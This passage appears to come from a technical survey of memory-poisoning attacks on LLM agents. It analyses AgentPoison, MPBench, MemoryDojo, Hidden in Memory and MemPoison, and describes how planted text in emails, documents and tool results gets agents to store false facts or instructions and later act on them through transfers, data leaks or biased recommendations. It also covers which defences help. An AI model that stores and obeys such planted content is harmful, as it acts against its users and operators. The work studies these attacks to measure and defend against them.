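On question answering, altering the trigger appeared to raise retrieval from 65.5% to between 85% and 93%. But normal accuracy, which is measured on requests without the trigger and so shouldn't depend on its wording, was 50–52% in those tests and 65.7% in the main results. The two sets of results probably came from different set-ups, so comparing them is a poor way to judge how robust the trigger is.

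Chen and colleagues also tried two simple defences. A perplexity filter rejects requests that a language model finds hard to predict, such as strings of random words. The other defence has a model rephrase the whole request before the search. They concluded that AgentPoison was resilient to both, and the results for the two agents in the main text support this. The end-to-end rate on the driving agent fell only from 57% to 47% with the filter and 50% with rephrasing, and the rate on question answering didn't fall with either defence.

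Rephrasing worked much better on the health agent, whose results are in an appendix. Retrieval fell from 98.9% to 34% and the end-to-end rate from 58.3% to 17%, with no loss of normal accuracy. The health agent's trigger was two tokens (words or word fragments) long, compared with five or six for the others. Rephrasing may remove a shorter trigger more easily, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

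### How realistic the access is

Chen and colleagues justify the assumption that an attacker can access the agent's database by arguing that an agent may rely on an outside retrieval service or on pages anyone can edit. This argument fits the question-answering agent best, because its passages come from Wikipedia. Even there, an attacker's edit would have to survive until someone copied the page into the agent's database.

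The defence is weaker for the other two agents. The driving experiences come from a published dataset, so the attacker would have to tamper with the dataset or with a copy of it. The health agent's experiences are records of its own successful work. An outsider would need a stolen account, a compromised supplier or help from an insider. Someone with that much access to a hospital's systems might be able to delete records without using the agent.

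AgentPoison also needs the trigger to appear in a later request. Chen and colleagues state their assumptions about the database and the embedding model, but not about this. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) lists the ability to put the trigger in a request as a separate form of access, which an attacker might get through prompt injection or by controlling the page where users type their requests. The pre-filled links that Microsoft found would be another route. An attacker who is also a user can type the trigger, but the harmful action then happens in the attacker's own session, with that session's permissions.

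In Gowda's tests of AgentPoison, retrieval of the planted records was 25% without the trigger and 100% with it. According to Gowda, earlier attempts to reproduce AgentPoison used requests without the trigger. An assessor who reads that an agent resisted AgentPoison should therefore check whether the test requests contained it. If they did, the assessor should also ask whether an attacker could get the trigger phrase into a real user's request. If not, the 25% figure is more relevant.

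### What tests on newer agents changed

Gowda used a store of 1,000 invented entries, such as reminders and preferences, and planted five more. The system retrieved five entries for each request, and Gowda counted a success if at least one of them was planted. The success rate was 100%, but this isn't directly comparable with the 81.2% that Chen and colleagues reported, because they required all the retrieved entries to be planted. Gowda's rate stayed at 100% when he replaced some of the entries with factual passages from Wikipedia.

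Newer models were less likely to act on what they retrieved. GPT-4o-mini took the harmful action in 20% of cases when it could only reply in text. With tools for email, files, calendar and credentials, it did so for 24 of 50 requests, or 48% (95% confidence interval 34–62%). Gowda compared these rates with 68%, a figure taken from Chen and colleagues' results. The planted entries contained blunt commands, which may have made them easier to refuse. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so these aren't rates for current agents. Still, because the rate was higher with tools, text-only tests may underestimate how often the same model takes harmful actions when it has them.

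On question answering, newer models followed planted records more readily. In *MIND*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) reran AgentPoison on StrategyQA with DeepSeek-V4, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models. Without a defence, retrieval succeeded for 43–52% of questions, and the target action rate was 71–75%. These results differ from Gowda's, possibly because a wrong answer to a trivia question doesn't look dangerous, so safety training is unlikely to make a model refuse to give it.

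The end-to-end rates in the rerun were 49–60%, close to Chen and colleagues' average. However, Liu and colleagues count every incorrect final answer as a success, so their rate has the same problem. Multiplying the retrieval rate by the target-action rate gives only 31–37%. Liu and colleagues also tested a small text classifier as a defence. With DeepSeek-V4, it left retrieval at about 53% and the target action at about 74%, both slightly higher than without it, yet the end-to-end rate fell from 60% to 36%. Because neither retrieval nor the target action fell, the classifier is unlikely to have stopped the attack, so most of the drop in the end-to-end rate probably reflects something other than poisoning.

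The largest change since 2024 is in how agents store memories. AgentPoison works only if the stored record keeps the trigger word for word. Mem0, a widely used memory system, has a language model rewrite each entry before saving it, and in Gowda's test this reduced retrieval of AgentPoison's records from 100% to zero. Databases that save the text unchanged remained fully exposed. Screening entries with a language model also helps. In a test by Wang and colleagues, an auditor of this kind reduced AgentPoison's success rate to below 15%.

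Newer benchmarks also assume weaker attackers. In MemoryDojo, for example, Yang and colleagues rule out both direct database access and a trigger in the request, so the attack depends on the agent saving the planted text and retrieving it during later tasks.

Memory systems often retrieve planted text without a trigger if the user returns to a topic related to the attacker's goal. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested this on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. In tests where the agent could take actions, the system retrieved the planted memory for 94–98% of requests related to the attacker's goal and 13–18% of unrelated ones. When the system retrieved it for a related request, the planted memory influenced the agent in 60% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least susceptible model, and 89% with Gemini 3.1.

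When a separate memory manager chose what to retrieve, the whole attack succeeded for 3–66% of related requests, depending on the model, and for at most 5% of unrelated ones. AgentPoison's trigger let an attacker choose exactly which requests would go wrong. An attacker without a trigger has to guess what the user will ask about, which isn't very difficult for a travel assistant or an online shop.

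## Testing whether outside content is stored and acts later: MPBench

In AgentPoison, the attacker puts records straight into the agent's database, so the results can't show how often an agent would store hostile text by itself. Dash and colleagues built MPBench to measure that, and presented it at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. In MPBench, the attacker controls only outside material, so an attack works only if the agent itself stores the planted content and that content changes what the agent does in a later session.

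### Two sessions and two checks

Every test case has two sessions. In the first, the user gives the agent an ordinary task whose material contains text planted by the attacker. When the session ends, the testers search the agent's memory for the target instruction, the one the attacker wanted the agent to keep. In the second session, without any further action by the attacker, the user asks for something related, and the testers check whether the agent's response reflects the target instruction.

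In the online shop, for example, the agent might summarise a supplier's email that contains a false claim about the refund policy. The testers would look for the claim in memory, then start a new session in which a customer asks for a refund.

Agents often reword what they store, so a search for the exact text would miss many successful writes. MPBench therefore uses a separate language model as a judge. For test case $i$, let $w_i$ be 1 if the judge finds the target instruction in memory after the first session, in any wording, and 0 if not. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the judge finds that the response in the second session reflects the instruction, and 0 if not. Over all $N$ cases, the two measures are

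$$\text{write rate} = \frac{w_1 + \dots + w_N}{N}$$

$$\text{later-effect rate} = \frac{w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_N r_N}{w_1 + \dots + w_N}$$

Dash and colleagues call these measures ASR and RSR. RSR, the later-effect rate, covers only the cases in which the agent stored the planted text, so an agent that almost never stores such text can still have a high RSR.

Dash and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human verdicts on a random sample, but they don't report the sample's size or the level of agreement. If the judge were wrong a few per cent of the time, its errors would hardly change a rate of 70% but could account for most of a rate of 5%. The second check is also broad, because it counts text that merely reflects the instruction as well as harmful actions and tool calls. An agent that only tells a customer about the false refund policy therefore scores the same as one that pays out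 the money.

### How the cases were made

MPBench has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. The tasks come from seven domains: files, web browsing, email, calendars, Slack messages, running scripts and using skills. Dash and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write the cases from templates that specify the kind of attack, the domain and the attacker's goal, such as stealing passwords or promoting a product. They checked the format of every case and read a selection.

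The same model wrote the follow-up requests, which are meant to make the agent recall the planted instruction. The later-effect rate therefore applies to requests on the attacker's chosen subject. Many of a real user's requests would be unrelated to that subject, so the rate across all of them would probably be lower.

Some of the harmless cases contain nothing worth storing, and others contain legitimate information that the agent should keep. Dash and colleagues use both kinds to measure how often a defence raises a false alarm.

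### Six kinds of planted content

The attack cases fall into six classes, which between them use all four write channels.

| Attack class | What the outside content does | Signal | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Tells the agent to store something | Strong | 600 |
| Conditional command | Tells the agent to store something once the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | Strong | 600 |
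| Repeated claim | Makes the same claim several times, so that a summary treats it as important | Strong | 600 |
| False fact | Presents a false statement as ordinary information worth keeping | Weak | 600 |
| False precedent | Describes a past task that never happened as a success | Weak | 600 |
| Harmful skill step | Adds a harmful step to a task that the agent then saves as a skill | Weak | 240 |

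An attack has a strong signal if a filter could find something suspicious in the raw text, such as a command to remember. A weak-signal attack looks like normal content, and the agent stores it because it seems useful. The labels describe how visible an attack is, not how much harm it does. They are also approximate. Dash and colleagues label the repeated-claim class as strong, but its template includes versions that hide the repetition in a document's natural wording.

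The conditional commands depend on the user giving a particular reply. MPBench always supplies that reply before the agent updates its memory, according to *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which used MPBench's cases to evaluate its own attack. A real user might reply differently or not at all, so the write rate for this class is an upper estimate.

### Results for OpenClaw and HERMES

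Dash and colleagues ran the cases on OpenClaw and HERMES with default prompts and memory settings. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. OpenClaw couldn't turn finished tasks into skills, so it has no result for the last class. The "both" columns show the share of all cases in which the agent stored the instruction and later followed it, calculated by multiplying the two published rates.

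| Attack class | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: later effect | OpenClaw: both | HERMES: write | HERMES: later effect | HERMES: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
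| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Harmful skill step | – | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

HERMES did worse than OpenClaw on both measures in every class tested on both agents. The largest difference in write rates was for false facts, which HERMES stored about eight times as often as OpenClaw.

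Explicit commands had the lowest write rate of any class on HERMES and the second lowest on OpenClaw, probably because they look most like an ordinary prompt injection, which developers train models to resist. Once stored, however, explicit commands changed the agent's later behaviour on HERMES in 86% of cases and conditional commands in 93%, compared with 42% for false facts and 35% for false precedents. An instruction may leave the model less room for judgement than a claim or a story.

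The skill results fit this pattern. A harmful step saved in a skill took effect 62% of the time, well above the rates for the other two classes with weak signals. This gives some support to Dash and colleagues' view that skills are a more damaging target than facts, although they could test this on only one agent, HERMES.

Some of OpenClaw's figures rest on few entries. It stored about 50 of the 600 false facts (a write rate of 8.33%), and about three of those had a later effect. With so few cases, the true later-effect rate could easily be anywhere between 2% and 16%. Some published rates also don't correspond to a whole number of cases, such as 18.25% of 600, which is 109.5. Some OpenClaw runs may have failed and been left out of the count, but the paper doesn't give the numbers behind the percentages.

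### Why multiply the rates

Take the 600 explicit-command cases on HERMES. The agent stored the instruction in 256 of them (42.67%) and later followed it in 221 of those 256 (86.33%). The attack therefore worked from start to finish in 221 of 600 cases, or 36.8%, which is the product of the two rates. Repeating this for each class and giving every class equal weight yields

$$\text{OpenClaw: } \frac{8.07 + 9.36 + 5.10 + 0.49 + 3.71}{5} \approx 5.3\%$$

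$$\text{HERMES: } \frac{36.84 + 70.50 + 59.50 + 27.17 + 26.00 + 35.97}{6} \approx 42.7\%$$

Without the skill class, which OpenClaw didn't face, the HERMES average would be 44.0%, so that class doesn't explain the difference between the agents.

HERMES stored planted instructions about twice as often as OpenClaw, and the stored instructions were nearly four times as likely to take effect, so the whole attack was about eight times as likely to succeed on HERMES. Comparing only the write rates would greatly underestimate this difference.

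Either rate alone can also be misleading about which attacks matter. On OpenClaw, the write rate is almost four times as high for conditional commands as for explicit ones (68% against 18%), but the later-effect rate is about three times as high for explicit commands (44% against 14%). The combined rate is 9.4% for conditional commands and 8.1% for explicit ones, so the two attacks are about equally likely to succeed.

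On HERMES, attacks with weak signals are stored almost as often as those with strong ones, with averages of 65% and 68%. But their combined rate averages only 30%, compared with 56% for strong signals, so Dash and colleagues' conclusion that the two are nearly equally effective holds only for storage. Weak signals are still a serious problem, since a 30% chance of success is high for text that looks harmless.

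The two rates have to be multiplied within each class before averaging, as Zou and colleagues also do. Multiplying OpenClaw's two average rates instead gives 6.0%, which is slightly too high because the attacks it stored most often weren't the ones that worked best afterwards. Zou and colleagues note that the two methods generally give different results.

The error is larger for the two-agent averages that Dash and colleagues give in their introduction, which are 50.46% for writes and 41.05% for later effects. Multiplying them gives 20.7%, but the average of the two agents' combined rates is 24.0%. Neither number helps much in choosing between the agents, because one has a combined rate of about 5% and the other about 43%.

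Yang and colleagues also found a wide gap between storage and effect in MemoryDojo. Four of five memory systems stored nearly all the planted text, but the text affected only 8–21% of later tasks.

### Why HERMES was easier to poison

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to HERMES writing to memory more readily and loading its notes into the system prompt at the start of every session. By contrast, they write that OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

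HERMES's documentation supports the first reason. According to Nous Research, the agent saves preferences, corrections and records of completed work without being asked, and by default entries need no approval. A background review after the agent's turn can also add notes or change skills. The false-fact results are also consistent with this reason, because that class contains no instruction to store anything and relies entirely on the agent to choose what to save.

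The published rates allow a rough estimate of how much each difference contributes. For the five classes that both agents faced, the table below combines one agent's write rates with the other's later-effect rates.

| Write rates from | Later-effect rates from | Average combined rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw | 5.3% |
| HERMES | OpenClaw | 10.3% |
| OpenClaw | HERMES | 25.0% |
| HERMES | HERMES | 44.0% |

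OpenClaw's combined rate would roughly double with HERMES's write rates and rise almost fivefold with HERMES's later-effect rates. This suggests that most of the gap between the two agents arises after the write, assuming the entries each agent stored were otherwise similar, which may not be true. An operator of HERMES might therefore gain more by changing how stored entries reach the model than by tightening storage policies, which Dash and colleagues recommend as the simplest first defence.

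It's less certain that automatic loading explains the higher later-effect rates, because OpenClaw also loads some of its memory automatically. An unofficial copy of OpenClaw's *Memory Overview* shows that it already did so in direct-message sessions in April 2026, close to the time of the tests, and that it also loaded notes from the current day and the day before. If OpenClaw wrote the planted instructions to those files and the second session followed soon afterwards, the model may have seen the instructions without searching its memory.

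MPBench's later-effect rate combines retrieval and action, so it can't show why OpenClaw didn't act on a planted instruction. The entry might never have reached the model, or the model might have received it and not followed it. Where the entry appears could also matter. HERMES puts its notes in the system prompt, where standing instructions usually go, while a search returns text in the middle of a task. Testing one agent with the same entries loaded both ways would separate these explanations.

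A comparison of OpenClaw with Claude Code also suggests that an agent can store planted rules more often but act on them less often. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, ran both agents on the same three models. OpenClaw stored the planted rule in 74% of trials and Claude Code in 67%. But in new sessions, the stored rule caused a leak in 56% of trials with OpenClaw and 82% with Claude Code. Claude Code automatically loads the start of its memory index, so its higher leak rate is consistent with loading being important, although the two agents differ in many other ways.

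Dash and colleagues' third explanation seems doubtful. They write that HERMES compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, which hostile text can easily reach. In Nous Research's documentation, that number is only the size limit on the main notes file, which HERMES doesn't compact automatically. It does compact long conversations, but through a separate process. Unless the version they tested worked differently, the limit doesn't explain why HERMES stored 85% of the repeated claims.

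### Is useful memory easier to poison?

Dash and colleagues argue more broadly from the comparison that agents which write and retrieve memory freely to do better on long tasks are "proportionally easier to poison". They call this tension between capability and security inherent.

MPBench supports only part of this. The agent with the freer memory was easier to poison, but Dash and colleagues didn't measure how well either agent performed long tasks, so they didn't show that its memory was more useful. They could have used the harmless cases to check how often each agent stored legitimate information, but they report only how defences handled those cases. Two agents are also too few to establish that risk rises in proportion to anything, especially when they differ in prompts, storage, tools and loading.

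There is some outside evidence that HERMES is the more capable agent. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on long series of tasks and compares HERMES with OpenClaw on six models. HERMES completed more full tasks with every model, and its average lead grew from 2.4 percentage points in the first trial to 5.6 in the second, which is consistent with HERMES learning more from experience. However, in four of the twelve comparisons it led by a single task. HERMES also used 1.9 times as many tokens as OpenClaw in the second trial, so the extra work could explain its lead as well as memory could.

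Zou and colleagues looked at usefulness more directly, across several types of memory. Across 36 test conditions, memory that helped more on normal tasks also allowed more harm when someone altered its contents. The estimated slope was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 1.08). This happens because a memory that keeps entries intact and returns them at the right moment does so for an attacker's false entries as well as for true ones. Zou and colleagues caution that their sample is small and don't extend the finding to agents in general.

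Graphiti, one of the five memory systems in MemoryDojo, is a counterexample. It had the highest rate of completed tasks and the lowest share of later tasks affected by the planted text. The attack may have lowered the other systems' task scores, so the scores don't measure usefulness alone, but the result shows that good performance and low exposure can occur together.

Whether useful memory has to come with this risk depends largely on whether an agent can tell its sources apart. Much of the useful content comes from the user and the agent's own work, so an agent that could save freely from those sources and sparingly from strangers' emails might keep most of the benefit with much less of the risk. If the agent has to rely on the model to judge where text came from, it will often get this wrong, and a more generous storage policy will then let in more harmful content along with the useful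 content.

### One model and labelled text

MPBench's rates come from a single model, and later tests suggest that the choice of model matters a lot. In Huang and colleagues' tests on OpenClaw, the stored rule caused a leak in 31% of trials with Qwen3-Max and 76% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the lowest and highest rates among their three models. All three exceeded the 17% later-effect rate that Dash and colleagues found with GPT-OSS-120B. The planted texts and tasks also differed, so the model is probably not the only cause of the difference, but OpenClaw's MPBench result clearly doesn't hold for OpenClaw in general.

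MPBench's ranking of OpenClaw as safer than HERMES may not hold either. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested both agents with their built-in memory on three other models, and the whole attack succeeded in about 52% of cases on OpenClaw and 53% on HERMES.

The way MPBench delivers the planted text is another limitation. In some cases, the agent receives a reference such as a file path and has to fetch the content with a tool, as it would in normal use. In others, including those for email, Slack and web browsing, the content arrives beside the user's request in a block labelled as external data, and the agent has instructions to treat it as untrusted. The paper doesn't report separate results for the two methods. Dash and colleagues write that the choice doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, but later list it as a limitation.

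How content reaches an agent may affect whether the agent stores it. Huang and colleagues gave OpenClaw the same material as plain text, as a PDF and as an image. It stored the planted rule in 99% of the plain-text trials, 67% of the PDF trials and 55% of the image trials. They suggest that plain text enters the task directly, while PDFs and images need an extra tool call, during which the agent is more likely to mark the content as untrusted. If so, MPBench's write rates could be too high because it places text beside the user's request. The warning label could make them too low, since a real email doesn't come with one. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

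Like AgentPoison, MPBench lacks a control. Dash and colleagues don't report how the agents responded to the same follow-up requests with clean memories. This hardly matters for many attack goals, such as sending data to an attacker's address, which an agent is unlikely to do by chance. But if the planted instruction tells the agent to recommend a popular product, the agent might have recommended it anyway. *MemPoison* (2026), a later test, specifies for each case how the agent should behave with clean memory and how it would behave with poisoned memory, which makes such coincidences easier to detect.

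Both agents are also still being developed. By November 2026, OpenClaw's *Memory overview* described a system that records where memory files came from and does not automatically load files marked as untrusted. The background process that moves notes into long-term memory also rejects untrusted material. MPBench tested OpenClaw before these changes, so OpenClaw's operators would need to rerun the cases on the current version to find out whether 5% is still a fair estimate.

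## Following planted content through many sessions

A rerun of MPBench on a newer OpenClaw would still end after the second session, in which the user asks about the subject the attacker chose. Two sessions are enough to establish whether a stored entry can do harm. But an agent in daily use goes on to do dozens of tasks, most of them on other subjects, and writes to memory after each one. A two-session test can't show how many of those tasks go wrong, whether the agent copies the planted entry into new entries, or whether the effect fades as ordinary notes accumulate. It can also miss entries that do harm only in combination with others.

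### One planted text, up to 60 tasks

Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to follow a single planted text through a long series of tasks. They chained tasks from AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, into 155 trajectories, each a fixed sequence of sessions with one task per session. The agent's memory and the state of the simulated world, such as bookings and bank balances, carry over from session to session. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack), and each trajectory has 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix the four domains and have up to 60 sessions. The last 31 repeat the mixed sequences with a long history of ordinary conversations already in memory.

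The planted text arrives in a single tool result, normally in the first session. Each domain has its own attack goal, such as a $10 transfer to a specific account or a recommendation of a specific hotel, and the benchmark checks every later session for it. As with MPBench, the published results don't include how often agents with clean memories take the same actions. This matters more for the hotel than for the transfer, because an agent might recommend the hotel without being attacked.

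There are two ways to count the later effects. Let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal in later session $t$ of run $j$, and 0 if not. Let $J$ be the number of runs and $n_j$ the number of later sessions in run $j$. Then

$$\text{runs reached} = \frac{\text{number of runs with } \sum_t z_{j,t} \ge 1}{J}, \qquad \text{tasks reached} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_t z_{j,t}}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

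Yang and colleagues call these behavioral reach (BR) and task-level behavioral reach (BRT). Suppose ten shops each have an agent that reads a malicious supplier email and then does ten more tasks. If every agent makes a wrong payment in one task, the attack has reached 100% of runs and 10% of tasks. If one agent makes a wrong payment in all ten of its tasks and the others make none, the attack has reached 10% of runs and still 10% of tasks.

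The next table has the results for the single-domain trajectories with GPT-5.6 Luna and planted text that nobody had tuned to the memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved for later tasks | Acted on, once retrieved | Tasks reached | Runs reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
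| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 24.73% |

Among the four systems that almost always stored the text, differences in how many tasks it reached come almost entirely from retrieval. Once the text was back in the context window, the agent acted on it 23% to 24% of the time with all four systems.

The way each system searches probably explains much of this. Graphiti keeps the full text of a session, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts left out the planted instruction. A-MEM returns notes that can keep much of the original session. Memora searches for facts and can then fetch the whole session a fact came from, so a search that matches a harmless fact can also return the planted text.

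The Letta results show why both measures are needed. The attack reached fewer runs on Letta than on Graphiti but about twice as many tasks. An average run has 7.6 later tasks, so the published rates imply about seven wrong tasks per run reached on Letta and between two and three on Graphiti. An operator whose agent has a Letta-like memory would probably see either no errors or errors on almost every later task.

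As a stress test, Yang and colleagues repeated these runs with text tuned to each memory system. The share of tasks reached rose on all five, to 9% on Graphiti, 21% on Mem0, 30% on Memora, 44% on A-MEM and 46% on Letta.

### Persistence and propagation

Planted content can return in a later session in two ways. In persistence, the system retrieves an entry that the first write created or changed. In propagation, it retrieves a later entry that carries the same content. For example, the shop's agent might store a supplier's false claim about refunds, apply it to a customer the next day and save a record of that case. The record is then a second source for the claim, and deleting the first entry would not remove it.

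Yang and colleagues compared snapshots of memory to tell whether planted content came back from the original entry or a later one. In the untuned runs, the original entry was the only source in 60–82% of the sessions where planted content came back. A later entry was the only source in 1–8%, and both kinds appeared together in the rest. Later entries therefore played some part in 18% of these sessions on Graphiti, the lowest share, and 40% on A-MEM, the highest.

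MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the record it passes on for storage, so planted content can spread only if the agent repeats it or acts on it, or if the memory system rewrites an older entry. An agent that saves its whole context window, including retrieved memories, might spread it faster.

In the stress test, later entries contributed more often, in 37–63% of the sessions where planted content came back. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries containing the same instruction can look like an established rule and so influence the model more. That may be right, but causation could also run the other way, because an agent that obeys an instruction more often leaves more records of having obeyed it.

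### Does a full memory protect the agent?

All the runs so far started with an empty memory, which few working agents have. For the last 31 trajectories, Yang and colleagues first loaded the memory with an average of 48 conversations (about 500 messages) from LongMemEval, a test of memory in chat assistants. Each trajectory ran once for each of the four attack goals. The fair comparison is with the same mixed-domain tasks without that history.

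| Memory system | Retrieved: no history | Retrieved: with history | Tasks reached: no history | Tasks reached: with history | Runs reached: no history | Runs reached: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% | 37.98% | 8.24% | 4.66% | 46.77% | 31.45% |
| Memora | 74.42% | 44.18% | 8.44% | 5.32% | 60.48% | 45.16% |
| Letta | 55.66% | 7.94% | 14.29% | 0.00% | 37.90% | 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% | 19.38% | 6.43% | 2.58% | 32.26% | 21.77% |
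| Graphiti | 13.17% | 5.32% | 2.73% | 1.54% | 25.00% | 12.90% |

The history hardly changed how often the systems stored the planted text, but it reduced how often they retrieved it by about 40% or more on every system. On A-MEM and Memora, the agent was as likely as before to act on the text once it was retrieved (about 12%), so the protection on those two systems came almost entirely from other entries crowding it out of the search results.

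A low rate per task can still affect many runs. On Memora, the attack reached 5.32% of tasks but 56 of the 124 runs (45.16%). The average run has 21 later tasks, so 5.32% amounts to roughly one wrong action per run. If those actions had been spread randomly across tasks, the attack would have reached about 59% of runs. They were somewhat clustered, probably because a planted instruction about payments mostly comes up when the agent is doing banking. Without the history, the attack reached 11–38% of the later tasks in its own domain and at most 6% of those outside it.

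Letta went from being the most exposed system to taking no harmful actions. Its core memory loads in every session. Without the history, reach on Letta stayed at around 15% even more than 30 sessions after the planting, while it declined on the other four systems. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories may influence what Letta promotes to the core and how it summarises new material. Automatic loading makes an entry last only if the entry first gets into the core memory.

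Ordinary work can have a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues planted the tuned text halfway through a single-domain trajectory instead of at the start, the share of tasks it reached fell from 46% to 7% on Letta and from 44% to 32% on A-MEM. On Mem0 the share rose slightly, from 21% to 25%, so new agents aren't easier targets with every memory system.

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much steeper drop in attack success with far fewer memories. They reran MINJA, in which an ordinary user poisons a shared memory by asking questions, on an agent that searches hospital records. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with a small Llama model. With six correct records already stored, two of them about the patient under attack, the rates fell to about 6% and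 zero.

They conclude that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital, where the system would hold millions of records. It is plausible that existing records weaken the attack, which supports the objection that Dong and colleagues' tests of MINJA left the planted records without competition. The size of the effect is much less certain. All the attacks used the same pair of patient numbers. The agent chose records by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and planted records that mention a second patient's number rank poorly on that measure. The four unrelated records and the two relevant ones were also added together, so the test can't separate their effects, and two records about a patient's own care might protect that patient more than a million about other patients.

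The attack also succeeded more often when the agent retrieved more records. When Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues raised the number from three to ten, the attack's success rate with GPT-4o-mini rose from 6% back to 38%. The store held six correct records and up to four planted ones, so if they reset it between attacks, the agent retrieved every record in it, including the planted ones. The attack still succeeded less often than with an empty memory. The correct examples seem to have made the model less likely to follow the planted ones.

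### False memories that wait for their subject

Crowding out works less well when the user raises the attacker's subject. *Hidden in Memory* calls its attack sleeper memory poisoning. A document the user shares causes the assistant to store a false memory about the user, which has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. The test has 700 pairs, each with a document and an attack goal. In 500 pairs the goal is to change what the assistant says, for instance by inventing a preference for a brand, and in the other 200 it is to change how an agent uses its tools.

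Storage rates depended heavily on the model and on whether the assistant itself chose what to save. When it did, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false preferences and 91.5% of the false memories about actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. When a separate program read the conversation and chose what to keep, the rates for false preferences were 75.0% with GPT-5.5 and 13.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's products.

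These rates came from text that the researchers had refined over many rounds. A cruder version, written as a fake user review, got false preferences into GPT-5.5's memory 4.2% of the time and into DeepSeek V4 Pro's 79% of the time. The researchers also took some attacks that had worked in the simulation and tried them by hand on the assistants' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. These results confirm that the problem exists in real products, but they reveal little about how often attacks would succeed in general, because the researchers tested only attacks that had already worked.

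To test later effects, the researchers put false memories among harmless ones and opened a new conversation. When the user's request was on a related subject, the memory manager retrieved the false preference 90–95% of the time, and the preference then influenced the reply in 42–85% of conversations, depending on the model. When the subject was unrelated, the manager retrieved the preference 3–8% of the time, and it influenced the reply in at most 6% of conversations. The whole attack, from document to biased reply, succeeded 41–74% of the time on related subjects and at most 1% of the time on others.

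Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the safest model for actions mainly because it rarely stored the false memory. Multiplying its rates for writing (6.5%), retrieval on a related subject (94%) and action after retrieval (60%) gives about 4%, close to the lowest published rate for whole attacks, 3%. An operator who adds a memory program that stores content more readily to the same model could lose most of that protection.

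The abstract on the conference's page for *Hidden in Memory* gives 60–89% as the rate of harmful actions among successful injections, but the results table gives it as the rate among memories the system had retrieved for related requests. The difference is small for those requests, because the system retrieved the memories more than 90% of the time. The figure would be far too high if applied to everything a user might ask.

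"Sleeper" also refers to what triggers the memory, not how long it lasts. The test has only one later conversation, without weeks of other work in between. MemoryDojo includes that work, and the planted text usually lost influence as more work followed it.

### Entries that do harm together or later

Someone who inspects entries one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. *MemPoison* tests this with 1,227 cases of three kinds. In the first, one entry is plainly harmful by itself, such as a false address for a company's server. In the second, the attacker spreads the falsehood over several entries. In one example, the attacker mentions in separate entries that there are two servers, that the newer one is faster, and what its address is. In the third kind, an entry has no effect until a certain task comes up, such as the month-end financial report. Unlike AgentPoison's trigger, that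 task arises naturally in the user's work.

The test covers ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and three ways of organising memory. An attack counts as a success only if the agent gives the answer the attacker wanted. The table compares agents that have no defence with agents that have a consistency check, which examines each new entry before it is stored. The last column is calculated from the other two.

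| What the attacker plants | No defence | With the check | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plainly harmful entry | 45.37% | 4.77% | 89% |
| Several entries, harmful together | 51.73% | 22.54% | 56% |
| An entry that waits for a context | 76.72% | 27.80% | 64% |

*MemPoison* attributes the weaker results in the last two rows to an inherent limit of checking entries as they are written to memory, because the harm doesn't yet exist when the check runs. This explanation is convincing for the combinations but less so for the waiting entries, since an instruction to send a copy of a report to an outside address is suspicious when it arrives, whenever the report is due. The check stopped more than half of the attacks that used waiting entries, and a stricter one might stop more.

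Combinations can fail because the system has to retrieve all the pieces together. If it retrieved each of three pieces 80% of the time, independently, it would have all three only 51% of the time. With write-time checks in place, 39% of the combination cases ended with the pieces in memory but not all retrieved. When the system retrieved all of them, they caused the wrong answer in about 84% of cases.

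To find out which entries were responsible, the researchers removed them from the retrieved set and ran the request again. Let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the changes in the agent's response after removing entry A or entry B alone, and $\Delta_{AB}$ the change after removing both. The interaction is

$$\Omega = \Delta_A + \Delta_B - \Delta_{AB}.$$

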